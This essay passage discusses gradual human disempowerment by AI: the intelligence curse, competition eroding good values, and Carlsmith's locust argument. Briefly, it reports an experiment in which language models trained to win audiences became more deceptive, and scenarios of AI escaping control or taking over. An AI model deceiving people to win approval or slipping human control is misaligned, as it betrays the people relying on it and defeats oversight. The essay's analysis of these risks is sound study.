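Losing control also matters to someone who judges by income if it makes a later disaster more likely. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, raising a person's income from 10 to 100 doubles her welfare, from 2.3 to 4.6 a year. Suppose that in return she accepts a yearly chance that those in power will permanently cut her income to 1, where her welfare is zero. Over fifty years, she gains on average if that chance is below about 3% a year. If she cares equally about her descendants and looks 500 years ahead, it has to be below about 0.3%. People alive today could therefore benefit from an arrangement that leaves their descendants worse off on average.

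### The intelligence curse

A government might stop looking after people even if humans still ran it. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the leaders' hold on power. A government funded mainly by oil has less need for people's taxes, and building a school doesn't get it more oil. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states. The resource curse is the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty.

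Drago and Laine think AI that replaces workers would put every government in this position. They expect the curse to be stronger than with oil, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. They dispute the idea that demand for things people prefer to get from other humans will keep everyone employed. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but if the parents have no income and the government gains nothing from educating their children, nobody will pay the teachers.

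The evidence for a "resource curse" is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. If anything, these figures understate the gap, since infant mortality excludes the deaths of older children.

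Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

Norway did much better than either country. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the healthiest, richest and best educated in the world. According to figures in *The Intelligence Curse*, the Norwegian government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Countries that depend almost equally on resource revenue can therefore fare very differently. The World Bank blames Congo's poverty on conflict, political upheaval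 and authoritarian rule.

Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. So resource money probably does the most harm where institutions are weak.

This gives existing democracies some reason for hope, but Norway isn't a full test of what AI might do. Its government still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and its economy depends on Norwegians' labour. No country has yet shown that a democracy survives when the state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

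Norway's experience suggests that a country should settle how to share the money before most of it arrives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likewise urges governments to pass a tax on the use of AI while they still depend on their citizens. The tax would be counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Drago and Laine point out that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. A tax small enough to avoid that might still prevent poverty, for the reasons given earlier.

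### Whether people could keep control

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but remains far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI because imitating a leading model has become cheap, and he sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. He argues that any one person would already be helpless if the rest of society combined against her, yet this hardly ever happens.

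Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion. British mill owners displaced handloom weavers by each buying power looms, without having to conspire. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. Humanity has never steered its economy as a group, so what people stand to lose is bargaining power, which they have always held very unequally.

Owners also have reasons to keep control of their machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, points out that an owner would not want to let such a company's assets serve the AI's own aims. This reluctance should prevent the crudest loss of control, but it helps less if the AI pursues profit as instructed and the owner can't afford to overrule it. It also doesn't help people who own no companies.

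Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect even the owners. He compares them with the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections before industrialisation but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Crafts's figures suggest that, up to 1860, landowners became poorer only in relative terms. Their share of national income fell by about three-fifths between 1770 and 1860, but growth in population and productivity suggests that output rose roughly fourfold, so their total rents probably rose by about half.

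Duvenaud also draws a comparison with kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. But English kings lost their power through force as well as gradual economic change. Their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, which looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment.

Another objection is that AI that obeys its users would give them more power. Everyone could have an expert AI adviser to invest their savings, read proposed laws and warn them when a company or politician was deceiving them. 80,000 Hours lists this as a reason the problem might solve itself. But some people would have better advisers than others, and the employees in Anthropic's trading experiment hardly noticed when theirs was weaker.

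Good advice also can't remove every conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for all. An adviser might correctly tell a fishing crew that the fish are running out and that stopping alone would only leave more for the other boats. AI could help the crews draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it, but it could also help one of them cheat. Whether AI would make such agreements easier overall is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

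Although people can vote without having jobs, Duvenaud argues that governments will have less reason to preserve democracy once machines can do the work and the fighting. He says democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. He adds that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, a state that tolerated as much disruption as it does today would collapse, so he expects governments to restrict protest.

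This reply assumes that people without jobs could still threaten a government, which might then respond by paying them, as Oman's ruler did. But autonomous weapons and surveillance could make repression easier. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the police and army still consist of people who might refuse an order.

Duvenaud also worries that voters would turn on one another. If everyone lives on a basic income and the total is fixed, any group that gets more leaves less for the rest. He compares the voters to baby birds cheeping for food. But he concedes that voters could campaign together for a larger total, which would benefit all of them.

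He estimates a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That figure includes risks other than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose some of their influence, and then AI escapes their control or takes over much faster. He finds it plausible that people could live indefinitely from a small share of the machines' output, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they would fail. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

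*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will improve without interruption. If progress stopped while some kinds of production still needed people, they would keep part of their bargaining power. But progress would have to stop before machines could run armies, farms and power stations, and the plateau would have to be long, because a brief pause would only give people more time to prepare.

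### Whether the economy serves people now

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject the claim that today's economy broadly serves people. They belong to the post-growth school, which argues that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they point out that billions of people can't meet their essential needs and that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries. These boundaries are estimated limits on how far people can safely disturb the climate, fresh water and other natural systems.

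These facts weaken the idea that people are safe as long as the economy needs their work, since many of those who can't meet their essential needs work hard. But the facts don't show that the economy has been getting worse for people, given the long fall in extreme poverty.

O'Neill and colleagues also argue that developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth as a goal. This overstates how closely an AI's goals would follow the economy's, because companies mostly train AI to do what customers will pay for, and some customers want medicine or legal advice. But a business can still earn more from a harmful product than a useful one, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

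O'Neill and colleagues would have governments set minimum standards, such as enough food, education and political voice for everyone, and keep resource use below a ceiling, instead of maximising output. They call this satisficing. By that standard, the bottom row of the earlier table would not count as a success if people had no political voice, even though they would be 76 times as rich.

A legal limit on how much land and energy the machines could use would prevent their owners from outbidding people for the rest, however rich the owners became. A country that adopted such a limit alone would probably lose data centres to its neighbours, so the limit would work best if many countries agreed to it.

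They also prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, because an income without work could leave people lacking purpose. Their analysis of 417 occupations gives this worry some support. On estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the least satisfying and meaningful. On estimates from 2023, that relationship weakens or reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers and therapists. Exposure doesn't mean those jobs will disappear, and a guaranteed job might not feel meaningful to someone who knew a machine could do it better. But people want much more care and teaching than they can afford, and a government could pay for it while voters still had the power to demand it.

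## Whether good values survive competition

Even if voters act in time to ensure that machines obey their owners, everyone owns a share of them, and the law protects property, people could still lose what they value if caring about anything besides growth is a handicap. Owners who reinvest all their income outgrow those who spend some of it on music and holidays, so most of the economy might eventually belong to families, companies or machines that pursue only growth.

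In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom disputes the idea that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life. He describes two ways competition could eliminate what we value. In the first, people who live as software replace parts of their minds with specialised programs that do the same jobs better. Each replacement helps them compete, but eventually nothing conscious is left. In the second, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and dancing spread among our ancestors partly because they were hard-to-fake signs of ability, which minds that could test each other directly would not need.

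Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Guive Assadi, who studies the risks of new technologies, explains the reasoning in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. If being conscious doesn't help a mind do a task such as filing a lawsuit, consciousness may be a useless burden, and minds without it could take over the work. This assumes that consciousness uses extra resources, and nobody knows whether it does.

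Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore outnumbered foragers and took most of their land, although according to one popular account farmers lived worse, with more disease and slavery. The farmers' distant descendants now live far better than either group did. Assadi thinks this could be temporary, because technology can't improve forever and software minds could multiply until each had only enough to survive.

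### Races that nobody wants

*Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014) collects cases in which competitors each give up something they value and all end up worse off. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
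|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

However many others have filters, a farmer always earns $299 more by switching hers off. If all of them do so, they earn nothing.

Alexander thinks such races have stopped short of disaster partly because resources were sometimes plentiful, people had physical limits, and competitors could make agreements. He expects technology to weaken all these restraints. Machines, for example, don't need the sleep that even a cruel employer has to allow workers.

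Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. That much generosity would not keep the filters on in the lake. Switching off one filter costs the other farmers $999 in total, so a farmer would keep hers on only if she cared about a dollar of their money at least 30% as much as a dollar of her own. But even completely selfish farmers would vote for a rule requiring everyone to use a filter, and slightly generous ones might take the trouble to report cheats.

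Batu El and James Zou named a 2025 paper "Moloch's Bargain" after the same problem, which Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* connects to Alexander's essay. They trained language models to win more customers, votes or attention from simulated audiences, and the models became more deceptive as they became more successful. The experiment shows how competition can make models less honest without anyone asking them to lie, though real audiences might catch more of the lies.

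### Carlsmith and the locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay treats two problems that need different remedies as one. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", he distinguishes between races that everyone would like to stop and competition in which good values are themselves a disadvantage.

He uses "goodness" to mean, roughly, the things people fear competition would gradually destroy, such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He doesn't define it exactly but insists that it differs from power. His examples of competition include evolution, war and rivalry between firms. In each, competitors want the same scarce resources, some process tries out different strategies, and winning makes it easier to win again.

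Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually lose this competition, but thinks human values might not. A parent who isn't good at fighting can still protect her children by hiring a guard. Similarly, an obedient AI could promote the values of someone who can't compete with machines.

The strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also gives a general reason to think that good values need not be a handicap. Suppose one agent wants to make people happy and another wants only to make paperclips. The first can copy everything the second does to gain resources, then use them to make people happy. If both are equally patient and capable, neither has an advantage. They could also agree not to waste resources fighting, since both want resources left for their own goals.

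Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as it can. Suppose two fleets leave for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. One travels at 50% of the speed of light, while the locust fleet burns every star system it passes to reach 50.5%. The locusts arrive about 50,000 years earlier. The first fleet could match their speed only by burning the stars it had come for. An agreement wouldn't help, because the locusts don't see the burning as a loss.

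The size of this advantage depends on physics. If both fleets could reach 99.9% of the speed of light without burning anything, burning could save at most about 2,500 years on the same journey. A fleet with good values that left 3,000 years earlier would still arrive first.

Nothing quite like a locust exists now, and Carlsmith admits that choosing the worst possible rival is slightly unfair. We should expect that some imaginable set of values could beat ours. He worries more about a gradual pull toward values like the locust's. A company that started out wanting money to make good cars might come to want money for its own sake, and grow faster as a result. Nick Land sees the same tendency in capitalism and welcomes it.

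### Where copying fails

Copying a rival's growth strategy works only if an agent still has its original values when it spends its resources. An exact software copy would have the same values, but competitors also have to design better successors, which may have different values. The table uses invented numbers for a mind that replaces itself with several successors in each generation.

| Checks on successors | Successors per generation | Share that keep the values | Descendants after five generations | Descendants with the original values |
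|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30% | 100,000 | 243 |
| Light | 9 | 80% | 59,000 | 19,300 |
| Thorough | 6 | 100% | 7,800 | 7,800 |

A mind that wants its values to last does best by only lightly checking what its descendants want, even though two-thirds of them end up wanting something else. A mind that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the checks and have more descendants than one that checks. This advantage would disappear if checking took almost no resources, so reliable ways of verifying an AI's goals with few resources would help good values compete.

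War can also make copying fail. Suppose two neighbours each have 100 units of resources, and one spends everything on weapons. If attacking takes ten times as many resources as defending, the other can stay safe by spending 10 and use 90 for what it values. If attack and defence take the same amount, it has to spend all 100 on defence and has nothing left for what it values. If attack takes less, even spending all 100 won't keep it safe. Two agents who wanted something besides weapons could agree to disarm, but Carlsmith's locusts would have no reason to, because they would enjoy the arms race.

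One reader of his talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space, and so expects unchecked locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value on average. This is a personal estimate about technology nobody has built. Another reader mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. If someone with few resources could start it, strong territorial defences would not protect against it.

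Some goods can't be postponed until the competition is over. A mother can delay buying a house, but not her daughter's childhood. Someone who expects to live another 40 years gains nothing for herself from a plan to reinvest everything for a century. And if rivals never stop competing, even an immortal agent may never be able to start spending safely.

The winning strategy may also do harm that no later spending can undo. Carlsmith worries that it could involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent who refuses to lie or torture can't copy a rival who does both, and an agent who takes time to consider whether a plan is cruel may lose to one who doesn't. He notes that a century is a short time in which to test all the ways to organise a society, though people take comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years.

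### Owners who never have enough

Economic selection can work through saving alone, without wars or spaceships. In the interview that Patel published, Philip Trammell compares two equally rich people, one who wants a human therapist and one who is happy with an AI. If both tire of machine-made goods equally quickly, they have about the same reason to save, so the one who prefers a human isn't at a disadvantage. But if one of them never tires of what machines can provide, perhaps because she wants to explore the universe, she will save more. Through the compounding described earlier, she will eventually own most of the wealth, and the economy will mostly make what she wants.

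Patel thinks some of today's richest people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but he has the company build data centres instead. This is weak evidence about what he ultimately wants, since someone who planned to give everything away in twenty years would also invest while returns were high.

The first of Alex Imas's three objections is that returns fall as people get tired of what capital produces, which gives the rich less reason to invest. Trammell points out that this depends on what an owner wants. Suppose one robot could become 100 by next year, but each would then buy only a hundredth as many concert tickets. Someone saving for concerts would gain nothing by waiting, while someone who simply wanted robots would have 99 more of them. Falling returns would therefore lead most people to spend, but those who want capital for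 its own sake might keep accumulating it.

Imas also points out that rich people die, and that past industrialists built libraries. Longer lives would weaken this check on fortunes, as would the trusts mentioned earlier. Finally, Imas argues that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. Once they are comfortable, they mostly want admiration, which they get by spending or giving. He concedes that anyone who did want wealth for its own sake would behave as Trammell and Patel fear, and he has no answer to the possibility that a few such people would be enough.

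Those few might not be misers. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who holds the total view and could always use more wealth to create more happy beings. She would save as patiently as any miser and might compete as well as one until she started to spend. Selection among savers therefore favours patience rather than greed, but it also favours people who keep postponing the good they intend to do.

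Imas suggests that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, because people who prefer other people to machines are more likely to find a partner and have children. But having more children doesn't necessarily give people more capital. If a few childless people accumulated nearly all the wealth, the economy would produce what they wanted, however many others wanted something else.

### How competition produced kindness

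*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk the AI researcher gave in December 2025, argues that the pessimists have misread evolution. Fierce competition produced human beings, along with love, play and a sense of fairness. Millidge thinks these traits survived because they were useful. Friends help each other through bad times, curiosity leads animals to discover new food, and anger discourages cheats.

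Competition has not made all living things alike. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete hard in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving to eat it or resist it, which stops it from taking over. A world of competing AI systems might stay varied for the same reason.

Traders can gain more from honesty than from cheating if they are likely to deal with each other again. Suppose two traders each gain 3 per deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If a trader who has been cheated never trusts the same partner again, cheating brings 2 more today but 2 less in every later deal. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of another deal is always more than one half. Millidge adds that AI systems could remember every past deal and perhaps read each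 other's thoughts, which would make cheating much harder.

The same game shows why Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperation. If one trader is so strong that the other can neither refuse to deal nor punish her, she can take 5 every time. Millidge replies that the weak can form coalitions, since a trader who is stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others together. That helps people only if the coalitions have a reason to include them. One of his readers notes that people have cooperated mostly with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

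Another reader objects that an AI that cooperated only for its own benefit would stop once the benefit ended, as a child stops asking her parents for lifts once she can drive. People keep a real friend even when the friendship stops being useful, because they care about the friend. Evolution gave people such lasting feelings partly because they couldn't work out the best response to every situation. Millidge accepts that AI systems with enough computing power might calculate each time whether to cheat, and would then have no values in the ordinary sense.

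Carlsmith gives different reasons why a world of locusts might not be worthless. The locusts would still need to understand physics, build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, their world would be full of conscious beings, and it might be as varied as a rainforest. But it would also have wars, and he gives no reason to think the beings in it would be happy. He compares the question to whether wild nature is good, which people already disagree about.

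Two centuries of rising living standards can't settle whether competition and good values will remain compatible. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, an online discussion, suggests that new technology can at first make societies both more competitive and better to live in, as vaccines and schools did. It also suggests that once no further invention can improve both, a society has to give up some quality of life to become more competitive, or the reverse.

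### Agreements, authorities and walls

Agreements work best against races like the one among the fish farms. A fine of more than $299 a month would keep every filter on, and all thousand farmers would be better off than without the rule. Somebody would have to inspect the farms, and a farm on the same lake but across a border might refuse to join. AI could help with inspections, as with the fishing crews. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about stopping races of this kind, but agreements don't work against a rival who likes the race.

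Bostrom proposed solving this with a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton could change which ways of life are most profitable. If pure accumulators' wealth grew by 6% a year and everyone else's by 5%, a tax that cut the accumulators' growth by one percentage point would remove their advantage. It could also forbid anyone to build machines with locust-like values. But it would have to stop the same competition inside itself, for example between departments competing for ever larger budgets, and find accumulators who pretended to have other goals.

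An authority that strong could become a tyranny, or preserve its founders' mistakes forever. Carlsmith compares it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. He still thinks the best futures need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least on competition from locusts.

How much of this danger people should accept depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose a well-run authority leads to a future worth 80, a tyranny to one worth −40, and unrestrained competition to one worth 20. The authority has the higher expected value if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below 50%. If Millidge is mostly right and unrestrained competition leads to a future worth 60 instead, that chance has to be below about 17%.

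Hanson is suspicious of the wish for control, which he traces in Overcoming Bias' *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* to the morality of small foraging bands. He thinks rich and peaceful societies can indulge that morality. He may be right about the wish's origin, but people can have good reasons to protect leisure or kindness even if their ancestors valued them for other reasons.

Defensible property would need much less central control. If owners could easily protect what they had, people with good values could stop competing and enjoy it, even with locusts nearby. But they would have to claim enough before the locusts did, and those who stopped to think about how to use it would risk arriving late. In a gradual takeover of the economy, according to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, the values of the most popular and successful AI systems would shape the future. People's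 early choices about what to build and buy could therefore matter a great deal. Strong defences would also prevent outsiders from stopping an owner who used her territory to make conscious beings suffer.
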